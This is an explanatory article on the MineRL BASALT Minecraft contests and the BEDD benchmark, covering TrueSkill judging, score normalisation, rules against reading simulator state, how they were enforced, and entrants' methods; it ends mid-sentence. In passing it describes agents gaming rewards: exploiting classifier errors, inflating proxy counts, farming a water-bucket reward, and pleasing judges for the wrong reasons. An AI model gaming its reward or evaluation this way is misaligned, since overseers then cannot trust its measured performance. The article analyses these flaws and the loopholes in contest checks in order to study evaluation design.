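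Next, the software chose the two agents whose comparison should most reduce the uncertainty in the ranking, and one seed for both. Both videos therefore showed the same starting place, so neither agent could win just by starting closer to a cave.

A judge then read the task description, looked at example videos and watched the pair. The 2022 form, which Milani and colleagues reproduce in BEDD, begins with factual questions about each player. For the waterfall task, judges answer whether the player created a waterfall and whether the video ends with the player looking at a waterfall that the player built. The second question rules out natural waterfalls. The organisers' behavioural cloning baseline for 2021 had learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically didn't make any, so a judge who went only by the final view might have given it credit for a natural one. The proposal attributes this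 failure to the demonstrations, in which pouring the water is a tiny fraction of the actions.

After answering the factual questions, the judge answered comparative ones, such as which player chose the better location, took the better picture or seemed more human-like. Finally, the judge decided whether the left or right player was better overall or the two had drawn, and justified the decision in at least 100 characters. Only this overall decision counted towards the ranking. The other answers help explain it, because an entrant couldn't learn what went wrong from a score alone.

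### One TrueSkill update

The organisers used TrueSkill to turn thousands of such choices into a ranking. Microsoft Research developed this rating system and Xbox Live used it to match players, according to the documentation of *TrueSkill*, a Python package that implements it. The system describes each agent's skill by a mean $\mu$, which is the estimate of that skill, and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. It assumes that an agent's performance in a match is its skill plus random noise with standard deviation $s$, and that the better performance wins. The chance of winning therefore depends on the difference between the two agents' skills, much as the preference model behind reward models depends on the difference between two rewards.

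Suppose new agent A meets agent B, which judges have already compared many times. With the usual settings, A starts at $\mu_A = 25$ and $\sigma_A = 8.33$, and $s = 4.17$. Let B have $\mu_B = 30$ and $\sigma_B = 1$. Ignore draws for now. The total uncertainty about the result is

$$c = \sqrt{2s^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2} = \sqrt{34.7 + 69.4 + 1} = 10.26,$$

and the difference between the agents, measured in units of that uncertainty, is

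$$t = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{c} = \frac{25 - 30}{10.26} = -0.49.$$

If $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point, A's chance of winning is $\Phi(t) = 0.31$. Now the judge picks A. The size of the correction depends on how surprising that is:

$$v = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)} = \frac{0.354}{0.313} = 1.13,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. For evenly matched agents $v$ would be 0.80, and if A had been the heavy favourite it would be close to zero. The new means are

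$$\mu_A = 25 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\,v = 25 + 6.77 \times 1.13 = 32.7,$$

$$\mu_B = 30 - \frac{\sigma_B^2}{c}\,v = 30 - 0.10 \times 1.13 = 29.9.$$

The uncertainty about A also shrinks:

$$\sigma_A^2 = 69.4\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c^2}\,v(v+t)\right) = 36.0,$$

so $\sigma_A$ falls from 8.33 to 6.0. A gains 7.7 points and B loses 0.1, because one surprising result says a lot about an agent nobody has seen and very little about one with a long record. Under Elo, the older system from chess, the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues preferred TrueSkill because it can handle comparisons of more than two agents at once and because Elo gives no estimate of uncertainty.

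*TrueSkill Extensions to the core model* explains that an agent wins only if its performance beats the other's by more than a set margin, and that anything closer is a draw. With a margin that makes evenly matched agents draw 10 percent of the time, a draw between A and B would have raised A to 28.3, since drawing with a stronger opponent is a good result. It would also have reduced $\sigma_A$ to 4.9, further than the win did, because a draw shows that A performed about as well as B, while a win shows only that A performed better by some unknown amount.

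Inferring from a draw that two agents are similarly skilled is less safe in BASALT than in chess. If both agents spend three minutes walking into a hillside, a judge will probably call it a draw, even if one of them is much better at finding caves in easier terrain.

### Combining four tasks

An agent good at caves may be useless at houses, so the organisers computed separate ratings for each task and then combined them. If $x$ is a team's mean rating on a task, $m$ the average over all the entries and $d$ the standard deviation across those entries, the team's score for the task is

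$$z = \frac{x - m}{\max(d,\, 1)}.$$

The overall result is the average of the four scores. Without the division, a task whose ratings spread widely would dominate that average.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the denominator can't fall below 1. If three agents have ratings of 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1, their standard deviation is 0.1. Dividing by it would give scores of −1, 0 and 1, the same as for agents rated 20, 25 and 30. With a minimum denominator of 1, the scores are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the task has almost no effect on the total.

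A floor of 1 also fits the noise in the ratings. In 2021, TrueSkill's estimated uncertainty for a single entry was typically about 0.7. If the errors in two ratings are independent, the uncertainty in their difference is $0.7 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.0. The floor therefore keeps the formula from magnifying differences that the judging couldn't reliably detect.

The floor determined who won the 2021 contest. Rescaling the published scores as if there had been no floor moves the winning team, KAIROS, from first place to fourth, and the runner-up to first. On the house task, where no team made much progress, the published scores have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so without a floor the formula would have multiplied the differences between teams more than tenfold. Scores on the cave and pen tasks also had standard deviations below 1. KAIROS won because of a very large lead on the waterfall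 task, the only one where the ratings varied enough that the floor made no real difference.

### How reliable were the judges?

In 2021 the organisers hired a small group of contractors, who judged 80 percent of their comparisons to be draws. In 2022 they recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and draws became much rarer.

| Task (2022) | Comparisons | Draws |
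|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 44% |

Milani and colleagues' retrospective on the 2022 contest warns that the fall may be due to the change of judges. The agents had also changed. Most teams now had access to VPT, OpenAI's model that had learned the game from video, so their agents could at least move around the game world. The agents seem to matter, because in 2022 the same pool of judges gave more draws on the two building tasks, where most agents achieved little, than on the other two. The 2022 figures don't show how much of the fall from 80 percent is due to either cause.

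The 2022 judges had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player, and have at least 10,000 accepted jobs on the platform. The organisers still threw out 417 answers, about one in eight, mostly because the written justifications contained duplicate or irrelevant text. The remaining 3,049 answers came from 65 workers, none of whom supplied more than about a tenth of the total.

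The organisers also entered two human experts, both BEDD authors, and an agent that pressed random keys. The judges put both humans far above every program and the random agent well below the behavioural cloning baseline, so they could tell good play from bad. The contest results depend on telling several mediocre agents apart, which is harder. In 2021 the top three teams finished with overall scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. An uncertainty of 0.7 on each task implies an error of roughly 0.35 in an average over four tasks, which is larger than the gaps between those scores. Shah and colleagues accept in their retrospective that a second round of judging might have ranked the three differently, though they saw a large gap between those teams and the rest.

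The 2021 BASALT proposal conceded that judges might give weight to things that don't matter. It argued that this was not a big problem for a contest, since entrants should aim for what the judges will favour, whatever the organisers care about. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking's fairness, but a weaker defence of BASALT as a test of whether agents do what people intend, because an agent that pleases judges for the wrong reasons would also rank highly. The proposal does say that outside a contest someone would need to check that the judges' verdicts reflect real value.

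Judging is also expensive. The proposal's estimate was about $100 per submission, which was too much to repeat throughout the contest. In 2022, judging cost $14,849.16, or about $870 for each of the 17 agents compared. The organisers paid $3.75 per comparison, expecting each to take 15 minutes. Workers took 5.12 minutes on average, so they earned nearly three times the intended $15 an hour.

In 2021, the organisers ran a public leaderboard to give entrants some feedback before the deadline. Visitors and fellow competitors compared videos, with a lottery as an incentive. Paid contractors with no stake in the contest then judged the finalists, partly to prevent sabotage. The leaderboard never collected enough comparisons to be reliable, and the final ranking looked completely different from it. Teams therefore spent months on their agents with little idea whether they were improving them. Shah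 and colleagues suspect that this was one reason BASALT drew 271 submissions while Diamond drew 1,190, and they recommend fixing such a leaderboard or leaving it out.

The scores also cannot measure progress from one year to the next, because they depend on how the other teams perform. An agent rated 27 scores 1 in a field with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 2. If the other teams improve until the mean is 27, the same agent scores 0. The interface also changed between the contests. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced a new version of the simulator in which agents see and act much as human players do, and have to open the inventory screen to craft anything.

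### BEDD turns the contest into a fixed test

BEDD, the 2023 dataset from the same organisers, addresses this problem by providing the 2022 videos of 17 agents: 13 teams' entries, the baseline, the random agent and the two humans. A researcher with a new method can run it on the published seeds and pay judges to compare its videos with the recorded ones, without paying again for comparisons among the old agents. New methods tested this way are all compared with the same opponents. But the seeds are no longer secret, so the test depends on researchers not training on them. Milani and colleagues also warn that researchers may overfit to these four tasks and mistake the result for progress.

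The 3,049 judgements include all the answers to the detailed questions, which makes 27,905 comparison points. The detailed answers show differences that the overall ranking does not. For example, the winning agent of 2022 made waterfalls almost as often as the human experts did, so a benchmark that recorded only whether a waterfall appeared would have scored them about the same. But the agent did much worse at choosing a location and framing the picture.

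The written justifications were less informative when Milani and colleagues ran an automatic sentiment classifier on them. Comparisons involving a human player drew significantly more positive comments, but the classifier found no significant difference between the winning program and the random one. The comments are still useful to read. The organisers hope researchers will train models on the judgements to give quick, rough evaluations during development, with people still making the final ones.

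The other half of BEDD is a training set of 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks, with 26 million pairs of an image and the action the player took.

| Task | Videos | Hours | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 91 | 60 seconds |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,230 | 97 | 84 seconds |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,833 | 89 | 119 seconds |
| BuildVillageHouse | 1,399 | 85 | 391 seconds |

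The 2021 entrants had only 40 to 80 demonstrations per task. For the new dataset, 20 contractors played for $20 an hour between April and July 2022, and three of the organisers added their own recordings. The retrospective on the 2022 contest gives the total as over 600 hours, but only BEDD's count of 361 hours matches 26 million steps at 20 per second.

BEDD counts 95 percent of the demonstrations as successes, but nobody watched them all to check. A recording counts as a success if the player ended the episode, instead of dying or running out of time, and this rule is sometimes wrong in both directions. One FindCave recording counts as a success although it lasts less than two seconds and ends with what looks like an accidental press of ESC. In 67 others, the player finds a cave but doesn't press ESC, then explores it and leaves to look for more. Those players did the hard part of the task,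 but an agent that imitates them will learn to leave caves after finding them. Milani and colleagues say such oddities make up less than 1 percent of the dataset and advise researchers to remove them or check them before training.

Some rough measures can also track an agent's progress during training, when human judges would cost too much. The number of time steps with a movement key held down approximates distance travelled. The number of right-clicks approximates the number of blocks placed, so an agent that never right-clicks in the house task cannot have built a house. Human players right-click around 180 times when building a house and between 20 and 40 times when making a waterfall or a pen.

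The measures are much weaker evidence of success, because an agent can raise them by holding down the forward key while pressed against a cliff, or by clicking 180 times at the sky. Milani and colleagues tell researchers not to train agents on these numbers because they "can be easily exploited".

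## What may entrants take from the game, and how is the rule enforced?

BASALT entrants could write their own rewards, script their agents' movements and pay people to label images. Apart from limits on computing and data, the organisers' only restriction on methods was that entrants could not take anything from Minecraft beyond what the supplied interface returned. This state-extraction rule applies to the agent while it plays and to the people who train it. The organisers found compliance harder to check during training, which happens on the entrants' own machines.

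### The wording of the rule

Rule 1 of Shah and colleagues' 2021 proposal forbids entrants from extracting information from the simulator beyond what the Gym environment provides. The ban applies during training "even if the resulting agent uses only pixels as input". In the proposal's example, an entrant may not extract whether the agent is in a village and use that as a reward.

Suppose an entrant in the animal-pen task wants to stop the agent from wandering off. Let $v(x_t)$ be 1 if the agent is inside the village at tick $t$ and 0 if it isn't. The entrant adds $v(x_t)$ to the reward, trains the agent and then discards $v$, because an agent needs no reward once training is over. The finished policy has the form $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, so a rule about play alone would permit it. Rule 1 also restricts where the parameters $\theta$ come from. If $A$ is the training procedure,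 the entrant may use

$$\theta = A(o, a, h, k),$$

where $o$ and $a$ are the observations and actions, $h$ is human feedback and $k$ is whatever the entrant knows or brings from outside the game. Training on the village flag would add $v(x)$ to the inputs.

The rules allow an entrant to train a classifier $c$ on images that people have labeled "village" or "not village", and to use $c(o_t)$ as the reward instead of the flag. The classifier will make mistakes that the flag wouldn't, and the agent may learn to exploit them, for example by standing on a hill outside the village and looking at the houses.

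AIcrowd (2021) defined the forbidden "internal state" in its official answers to entrants' questions, giving as examples the distance to a tree and a list of the blocks all around the player. The definition is wider than privileged information because it covers both facts the agent couldn't perceive and facts an agent would normally have to infer from what it perceives. For example, an entrant may not read the distance to a tree from the game, even if the tree is in plain view and its distance could be estimated from its size in the image.

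For the 2022 contest, AIcrowd wrote into the rules that the ban applies to both training and testing code. It also confirmed there that entrants could hard-code movements and use computer vision to find objects in the image.

These texts cover taking information out of the game but are less clear about changing the game, for instance by starting practice episodes inside caves so that the agent sees more caves. Diamond's 2021 rules, as AIcrowd published them, were stricter on this point because they required every interaction with the game to go through `step`. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues ask researchers not to modify the environments in any way.

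BEDD also asks researchers to use only the images. During development, they may read other observations as long as the system that acts sees only pixels. Read narrowly, this exception lets a researcher print the agent's coordinates to track down a bug. A wider reading would also let the researcher compute a training reward from those coordinates, and would make the village flag legal. The narrow reading fits better with BEDD's flat statement that only pixel observations should be used, and with the contests it came from. But the exception limits only what the agent sees, so two papers could follow the guideline in good faith and train on quite different information.

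### What the interface returned

The rule's effect depends on what the interface returned to agents, which the organisers changed between the two contests. In 2021 agents received inventory counts and the item in hand as well as the image. This was true of all four tasks according to MineRL's documentation, but according to AIcrowd's contest page, FindCave agents received only the image. The discrepancy matters little, because FindCave agents start with only one snowball.

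The counts are more useful in the waterfall task. The documented starting kit includes one full water bucket. When the agent pours out the water, the number of full buckets falls from 1 to 0. A 2021 entrant could therefore write

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the number of full buckets fell at tick } t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A reward based on the inventory's bucket counts is legal because the counts arrive through the interface, even though they come straight from the game's memory and don't require recognising a bucket in an image. But it is a poor reward, since the agent could earn it repeatedly by pouring the water into a hole, scooping it up and pouring it out again. According to Shah and colleagues' retrospective, obsidian, the runner-up in 2021, gave its agents both the inventory and the item in hand.

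MineRL lists version 0.4 of its software for the 2021 contests and version 1.0 for BASALT 2022. In version 1.0, the agent no longer receives the inventory by default, which MineRL lists as a major change. An entrant who wanted the same bucket reward in 2022 therefore had to write or train a program to recognize the bucket's icon on the screen.

Even an image can reveal simulator state. In Minecraft, pressing F3 opens a debug overlay that shows the player's exact coordinates, so a pixel-only rule depends partly on which keys the agent can press. The 23 keys that MineRL gives the agent don't include F3, so the agent can't open the overlay itself. Baker and colleagues asked the human players they recorded for VPT not to press F3, but warned that some may have done so anyway.

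### What the recordings held

The software that recorded the 2021 demonstrations saved much more information than agents would receive. Shah and colleagues' proposal lists the player's inventory, health and achievements, each item picked up, distances to objectives, and details of any open menu. The organisers processed the recordings before release, citing ease of use rather than the state-extraction rule.

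Entrants probably never received most of the extra features. MineRL's *Downloading and Sampling The Dataset* describes a loader that returns each recorded step as a state, an action, a reward and a flag for the end of the episode. The documentation for the BASALT tasks defines the state as the image, the inventory and the item in hand. An entrant who used the loader as documented would have received the inventory, but no distances, health or achievements.

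OpenAI removed the forbidden information from the recordings for the 2022 contest. Baker and colleagues explain that they did this to avoid confusion with the rules and planned to upload the unmodified files after the contest. The general recordings of Minecraft play they had collected for VPT still contained this information. For each tick, a file could hold the player's coordinates, direction of view, full inventory and running statistics, such as the distance walked. Each segment of up to five minutes also came with a saved copy of the world from the start of the segment.

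AIcrowd let 2022 entrants upload some of these general recordings. With the coordinates, an entrant could label every image from below a certain height as "underground" and train a cave detector without anyone looking at the images. With the saved world, the entrant could look up every block. The rules allowed the recordings without mentioning the coordinates or the saved world. But OpenAI had removed forbidden information from the contest files, so an entrant could hardly have assumed that the same information was fair to use from another file.

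### Borderline cases

KAIROS, the team that won in 2021, used a lot of knowledge about Minecraft without breaking the rule. Its members trained a classifier on about 82,000 images that people had sorted into twelve classes, such as caves, mountains and animals. Whenever the classifier predicted with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave, a script threw the snowball to end the cave task. BASALT allowed the script because it acted on the classifier's prediction from the image, but it would have been disqualified from Diamond's research track, where entrants were not allowed to write behaviour by hand.

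KAIROS also estimated the agent's position from its own actions. A Minecraft player walks at about 4.317 metres per second and a tick lasts 0.05 seconds, so each tick of walking adds

$$4.317 \times 0.05 = 0.216 \text{ metres}.$$

After 100 ticks of walking straight ahead, the estimated distance is 21.6 metres. The team took the walking speed, which is the same in every world, from the public Minecraft Wiki. Entrants may not read the agent's real coordinates, because those are specific to one world at one moment. The estimate can differ from the agent's real position. For example, if the agent walks into a fence and keeps pressing forward, a simple estimate keeps growing while the agent stands still.

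Entrants may not train their agents on labelled images generated by the Minecraft engine. A commenter on the contest's announcement asked whether designers could have the engine produce many pictures of trees, train a network to recognise trees from them and build the network into the agent. BASALT's lead organiser said no. The finished detector would take in only pixels, as KAIROS's classifier did, and the two networks might behave in the same way, but their labels come from different sources. The engine can label its pictures automatically because it put the trees there, whereas people had to label KAIROS's images. Labelling 82,000 images by hand takes nearly 23 hours at one image per second, and using the engine would save an entrant that work.

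Entrants could also let an agent consult the supplied demonstrations while it played. In the AIcrowd forum thread *Is it allowed to access provided demonstrations during inference?*, the organisers agreed to this and said the evaluation machines would already have the recordings.

Entrants would have had to change some methods of learning from people before using them. AIcrowd's 2021 page suggests asking people to correct an agent's attempts, for example by pointing out a good moment to make a waterfall. It links to earlier work that used corrections in *Mario*, but notes that parts of that method rely on simulator state, which BASALT forbade entrants to use.

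The organisers supplied some signals computed from hidden state. MineRL's older tasks, which entrants could use for quick experiments, return rewards through the ordinary interface. In 2022, entrants could also start from any of OpenAI's published VPT models, some of which Baker and colleagues had trained further with a reward for progress towards a diamond pickaxe. The rule barred entrants from computing such a reward from the game's memory, but they could use a network already trained with it. The rule therefore restricts what entrants extract themselves, but doesn't guarantee that an agent was trained without hidden state.

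### How the organisers checked

Each team submitted its trained agents and the code used to train them. The organisers ran the agents, so an agent could use hidden state during play only if the submission included code that bypassed the interface. The rules were harder to enforce for training, because an entrant could train an agent with the village flag and then submit different training code that did not use it.

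To catch this, the organisers read the leading teams' training code and then ran it to train a new agent. If the code had not produced the submitted agent, the new one would probably behave differently. Retraining served only to find cheats, and the ranking was still based on the submitted agents. The organisers never planned to run the training code for most entries.

To keep retraining affordable, the contest limited training to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback for all four tasks together. An early draft in the proposal had suggested about \$100 of computing and five hours of feedback for each task. Paid contractors replaced the people who had given feedback to the original team. They worked through an English-language interface, and the published rules allowed the team at most ten pages to explain it. AIcrowd warned that answers might take hours to arrive and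 that contractors might struggle to play Minecraft over a remote connection, which made it risky to ask for new demonstrations during training.

The ten-hour limit covered only feedback that the training code requested while it ran. Teams could collect other labels beforehand and upload up to 30 megabytes of data in total. At the agents' 2021 resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, 82,000 uncompressed images would take up about a gigabyte. But if the images came from the supplied demonstrations, a team would only have to upload a frame number and a class for each one, which would take less than one megabyte at ten bytes per label.

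Without a size limit, a team could hide a finished agent in its training code and have the "training" copy it. The organisers therefore deleted every file over 30 megabytes before retraining. In the forum thread, they told entrants not to split a larger dataset into smaller files and said that reviewers would look for this.

Thirty megabytes is still enough for about 7.5 million network weights at four bytes each, which could hold a small tree detector. A separate rule allowed outside pretrained models only if they had not been trained on Minecraft data and were public by a set date (4 June 2021 for the first contest and 1 July 2022 for the second). A network trained on ordinary photographs was acceptable. The VPT models were the exception in 2022, and they didn't count towards the size limit. In 2021 the evaluation machines had no general network access, so a submission couldn't download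 a forbidden model while running.

The organisers disqualified nobody in 2021. Shah and colleagues report that the retrained agents of the teams in contention for prizes behaved like the submitted ones. This is fairly good evidence that those teams submitted their real training code, but weaker evidence that no hidden state had influenced the code or the data. The organisers of the Diamond contest had already published one winner that they later disqualified.

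BASALT accepted almost any method, so its checkers, unlike Diamond's, didn't have to decide whether an edge detector or a scripted action relied on too much human knowledge. In their retrospective on the 2022 competition, Milani and colleagues say that strict rules on methods require extra checking and constant clarification of the fine distinction between what is allowed and what isn't. BASALT used separate prizes to reward interesting research.

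### What the checks can miss

Retraining only tests whether the submitted code and data produce a similar agent. It can't show how the entrant chose them.

An entrant could train 50 cave-finding agents with different learning rates and network sizes, use the simulator to count how often each agent ends its episode in a cave, and write the best settings into clean training code. The organisers would find nothing forbidden in that code, and retraining would reproduce the good agent. BASALT's lead organiser acknowledged this loophole but thought it would be difficult to use and not worth the effort, even for someone willing to cheat.

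A choice among 50 settings can carry only a little information, at most $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits, whereas a reward computed from hidden state can guide the agent at every tick. But those few bits may be valuable in BASALT, where honest entrants had no automatic score, because a program that counts caves could test 50 agents overnight.

Reviewers also can't tell from the training code or the uploaded label file alone whether a person assigned the labels or a program read them from the game. Retraining would use the same 82,000 class numbers and produce the same classifier either way. A reviewer could ask the team how it made the labels, or check whether they are suspiciously accurate for objects that are barely visible.

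The comparison between the submitted and retrained agents is also loose. Under the 2022 rules, organisers were to contact a team if they judged its retrained agent to be "significantly worse". They needed some tolerance because training runs can vary and new contractors may give different feedback. An entrant who gained only a little from hidden state could stay within that tolerance.

Researchers who use BEDD outside a contest face none of these checks. Its guidelines don't require anyone to retrain their agents, and they set no limits on computing, data or pretrained models. The lead organiser said the benchmark would rely on researchers to follow the rules, as science relies on them to report results honestly. Most violations would probably be careless rather than deliberate. For example, a later Minecraft simulator, documented by CraftJarvis, returns nearby blocks and creatures in the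 same bundle of data as the image, so a researcher could pass forbidden data to the agent with one line of code.

Milani and colleagues wrote BEDD's guidelines partly because many earlier papers had claimed to solve the diamond task under easier conditions. Some gave the agent the full game state, while others redesigned its actions or simplified the game. Milani and colleagues ask researchers to state such changes and apply them equally to every method they compare. Readers can then tell which results are comparable, if the paper describes its training as carefully as its agent.

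The main differences between the contests and BEDD are as follows. The Diamond rows describe the 2021 rules.

| Contest or benchmark | What the agent observes | Reward | Scripted behaviour | Simulator state in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, research track | Image and 64 disguised numbers | Contest points; no hand-written shaping | Forbidden | Only what the interface returns |
| Diamond, intro track | Image, inventory and item in hand | Contest points; entrants may add shaping | Permitted | Only what the interface returns |
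| BASALT 2021 | Image, inventory and item in hand (sources differ on FindCave) | None supplied; entrants may write one from the observations | Permitted | Only what the interface returns |
| BASALT 2022 | Image only | None supplied; entrants may write one from the image | Permitted | Only what the interface returns |
| BEDD | Image only | None supplied for the four BASALT tasks | No explicit ban; any redesign of the actions must apply to all methods compared | Developers may read it; the guideline is unclear on training rewards |

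## What did BASALT entrants build, and how well did it work?

BASALT's entrants had recordings of people doing the tasks but no reward, so the obvious first step was behavioural cloning. The organisers supplied a cloned agent as a baseline in both years. Most of the best entries worked around cloning's tendency to omit actions that people take only once or twice in an episode.

### Why a cloned agent doesn't pour the water

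Shah and colleagues suspected that the 2021 baseline walked up to waterfalls but seldom made one because pouring is such a small part of the demonstrations. The cloning loss shows how little one action counts. The average waterfall recording in BEDD lasts 84 seconds, or 1,680 ticks. Suppose the player pours on one of them. A network that has learned nothing about when to pour can give the action a probability of 1/1,680 on every tick. This adds $-\log(1/1680) = 7.4$ to the loss on the tick when the player pours, and about 1.0 over all the other ticks. Perfect knowledge of when to pour would therefore save 8.4 per recording. If the network instead raised the probability it gives to the player's movement keys from 0.90 to 0.91, it would save

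$$1680 \times \log\frac{0.91}{0.90} = 18.6.$$

So training gains more from slightly better walking than from the action that the task is about.

Rare actions can also cause problems when the agent plays. Suppose the network gives pouring a 20 percent probability at a good spot. An agent that always takes its most probable action will still never pour. If it instead samples actions in proportion to their probabilities, it will soon pour, but it will also sometimes take improbable actions everywhere else. If it gives "end the episode" a probability of 0.001 on every tick, it has a 63 percent chance of quitting within 50 seconds.

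More data didn't solve the problem. The 2022 dataset had 4,230 waterfall recordings, more than 50 times as many as in 2021, and cloning now started from VPT, a model that could already play Minecraft. Yet *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cloned VPT model made no successful waterfalls in the 2022 test worlds.

### 2021: scripts around a classifier

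KAIROS, the winning team in 2021, used cloning only for walking. According to Shah and colleagues, the team masked out every action in the demonstrations except movement before training. A person then wrote short scripts for the rare actions, such as pouring water, placing fences or throwing the snowball. A state machine, a program that tracks the current stage of the task, controlled when the agent switched from walking to a script.

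The state machine relied on KAIROS's image classifier and its estimate of the agent's position. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, describe how the two worked together. Whenever the classifier reported animals, the program marked the place on a map, so that the agent could go back for them after building the pen. Rare scenes caused trouble for the classifier too. "None" made up 54 percent of the labels and "inside a cave" 1.3 percent. The team therefore gave each class a sampling weight of

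$$1 - \frac{N_i}{M},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of labels in the class and $M$ the total. The weight comes to 0.99 for "inside a cave" and 0.46 for "none", so training drew cave scenes about twice as often as empty ones.

Goecks and colleagues also tested which parts of the agent mattered. They compared it with a cloned agent, with a version that kept the scripts but walked at random, and with the contest's human recordings. Seven people made 268 comparisons, which gave these TrueSkill ratings for task performance:

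| Task | Cloning only | Scripts and random walking | Full KAIROS agent | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |

The ratings have standard deviations between about 1.2 and 2.5, so many of the differences are too small to interpret. The three programs were indistinguishable at finding caves, where a script can help little. Scripts helped most on the waterfall task. KAIROS's higher rating than people on that task is weak evidence that it performed better, because the gap is about the size of the error and the human recordings included failed attempts.

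The judges also found the full agent more human-like than the cloned one, although only the cloned agent had learned everything from people. Goecks and colleagues attributed this to a script that got the full agent out of water, where the cloned agent could get stuck. KAIROS also won the contest's prize for the most human-like behaviour.

### 2021: a Q-function with a memory

obsidian, the runner-up, used no scripts and no labelled images. It trained its agents with inverse Q-learning, or IQ-Learn, on the demonstrations and the agents' own play. A Q-function, $Q(h, a)$, estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ after seeing the history $h$. IQ-Learn relies on the fact that, for an agent that favours actions with higher Q-values in a particular way, this one function determines both the policy and the reward:

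$$\pi(a \mid h) = \frac{e^{Q(h,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(h,b)}}, \qquad V(h) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(h,b)}, \qquad r(h,a) = Q(h,a) - \gamma V(h').$$

Here $V(h)$ is the value of the situation, $h'$ is the history one tick later, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose pouring has a Q-value of 3 and walking on has a Q-value of 1. The agent pours with probability $20.1/(20.1 + 2.7) = 0.88$. If the situation after pouring has a value of 2.5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the implied reward for pouring is $3 - 2.475$, or about 0.5.

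Training adjusts $Q$ so that the implied reward is high for what the demonstrators did. The team doesn't have to write a reward or, as in older methods, alternate between guessing a reward and training an agent on it. The value of an action depends on the situation it leads to, whereas behavioural cloning treats each tick separately.

obsidian's network also had a memory, a component called an LSTM that carries information from one tick to the next. With it, the agent learned to swim, which takes the same action many times in a row. In the waterfall task, it learned to stay near the water and end the episode after pouring, instead of wandering off. Shah and colleagues say this often made the difference between success and failure. But obsidian still needed a hand-set rule for one rare action: the agent could end an episode only when its probability of doing so passed a threshold, because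 it otherwise tended to stop too early.

### 2021: a reward model that didn't help

NotYourRL, which placed third, came closest to the approach the organisers had in mind. The team designed a system that would train a Q-network by imitation, then improve it using a reward model trained on human comparisons of short clips. They ran short of time and replaced the human judges with three rules: a clip of a person always ranked above a clip of the agent, a clip of the agent ranked above a clip of random play, and a later clip ranked above an earlier one.

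NotYourRL's reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team dropped the reward model and submitted the network it had trained by imitation alone, so its third place is not evidence in favour of learned rewards.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a network could easily tell the clips apart without learning much about the task. For instance, it could get most comparisons right by recognising a human player's smooth camera movements, even if it had no idea what a pen is. It would then reward the agent for moving the camera smoothly. They expect real human judgements to work better, but NotYourRL's experiment didn't test this.

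Automatic comparisons can work on a simpler task. *DIP-RL* (2023) also infers preferences from demonstrations and uses those preferences to train a reward model. In its best episode, the agent chopped as many logs as people did in theirs. But logs are easy to count, so the result doesn't show that the method can learn a goal that is hard to write down.

None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback, although the contest allowed ten hours of it. The three prize-winners did well on different tasks. KAIROS scored 2.81 on waterfalls and close to zero on the other tasks. Team obsidian led on caves with 1.07, and NotYourRL led on pens with 1.59. No team scored above 0.18 on houses, where the behavioral-cloning baseline was only 0.30 behind the top score.

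### 2022: four ways to use VPT

In 2022 the organisers gave all entrants VPT, so agents could walk around from the start. According to Milani and colleagues, the agents differed in whether they could place blocks and whether their actions fitted together.

GoUp, the winner, used much the same design as KAIROS had in 2021. A fine-tuned VPT model controlled the agent's walking, image detectors recognised the target, and scripts did the rest. The team labelled about 26,000 images, including 10,000 of caves and holes, 10,000 of flat or uneven ground and 4,000 of animals. The team didn't fully trust the flat-ground detector, so when it detected a building site, a script moved the agent about and compared the images from before and after to check that the ground was flat. If it wasn't, the agent dug or filled in blocks, and moved on if that failed.

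Another set of scripts built the house from pillars, walls and a door. These scripts worked only if the agent faced exactly along the grid of blocks. GoUp couldn't read the agent's angle directly from the game, so it found the edges of the blocks with the Hough transform, a standard way of finding straight lines in an image. It then turned the agent until the edges lined up.

UniTeam, which placed second, built an agent that copied recorded players directly. It used VPT to turn each moment of the recordings, and the agent's current situation, into a list of numbers, then found the recorded moment closest to the current one. The agent repeated what the player did next, and searched again after 128 ticks or when its situation differed too much from the recording. Adding a new task requires new recordings but no training.

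Four members of UniTeam tested the method further in *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold et al., 2024), using 100 of the 5,466 cave recordings. It found caves in 43 percent of episodes, against 24 to 33 percent for three cloned VPT models. An imitation method that rewards the agent for fooling a discriminator never succeeded. Each method was run three times in each of 20 worlds, so the search method succeeded in about 26 of 60 episodes and the best cloned model in about 20, a difference that could be partly luck. The researchers also disabled the ESC key, because a cloned agent would probably ignore such a rare action, and counted five seconds in a cave as success, so the test measured exploration but not the decision to stop.

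voggite, in third place, went after the rare actions themselves by giving them more weight in the cloning loss. Suppose people pour on one tick in 1,000 and the loss counts each such tick 100 times. A network that can't tell the right moment from any other will now give pouring a probability of

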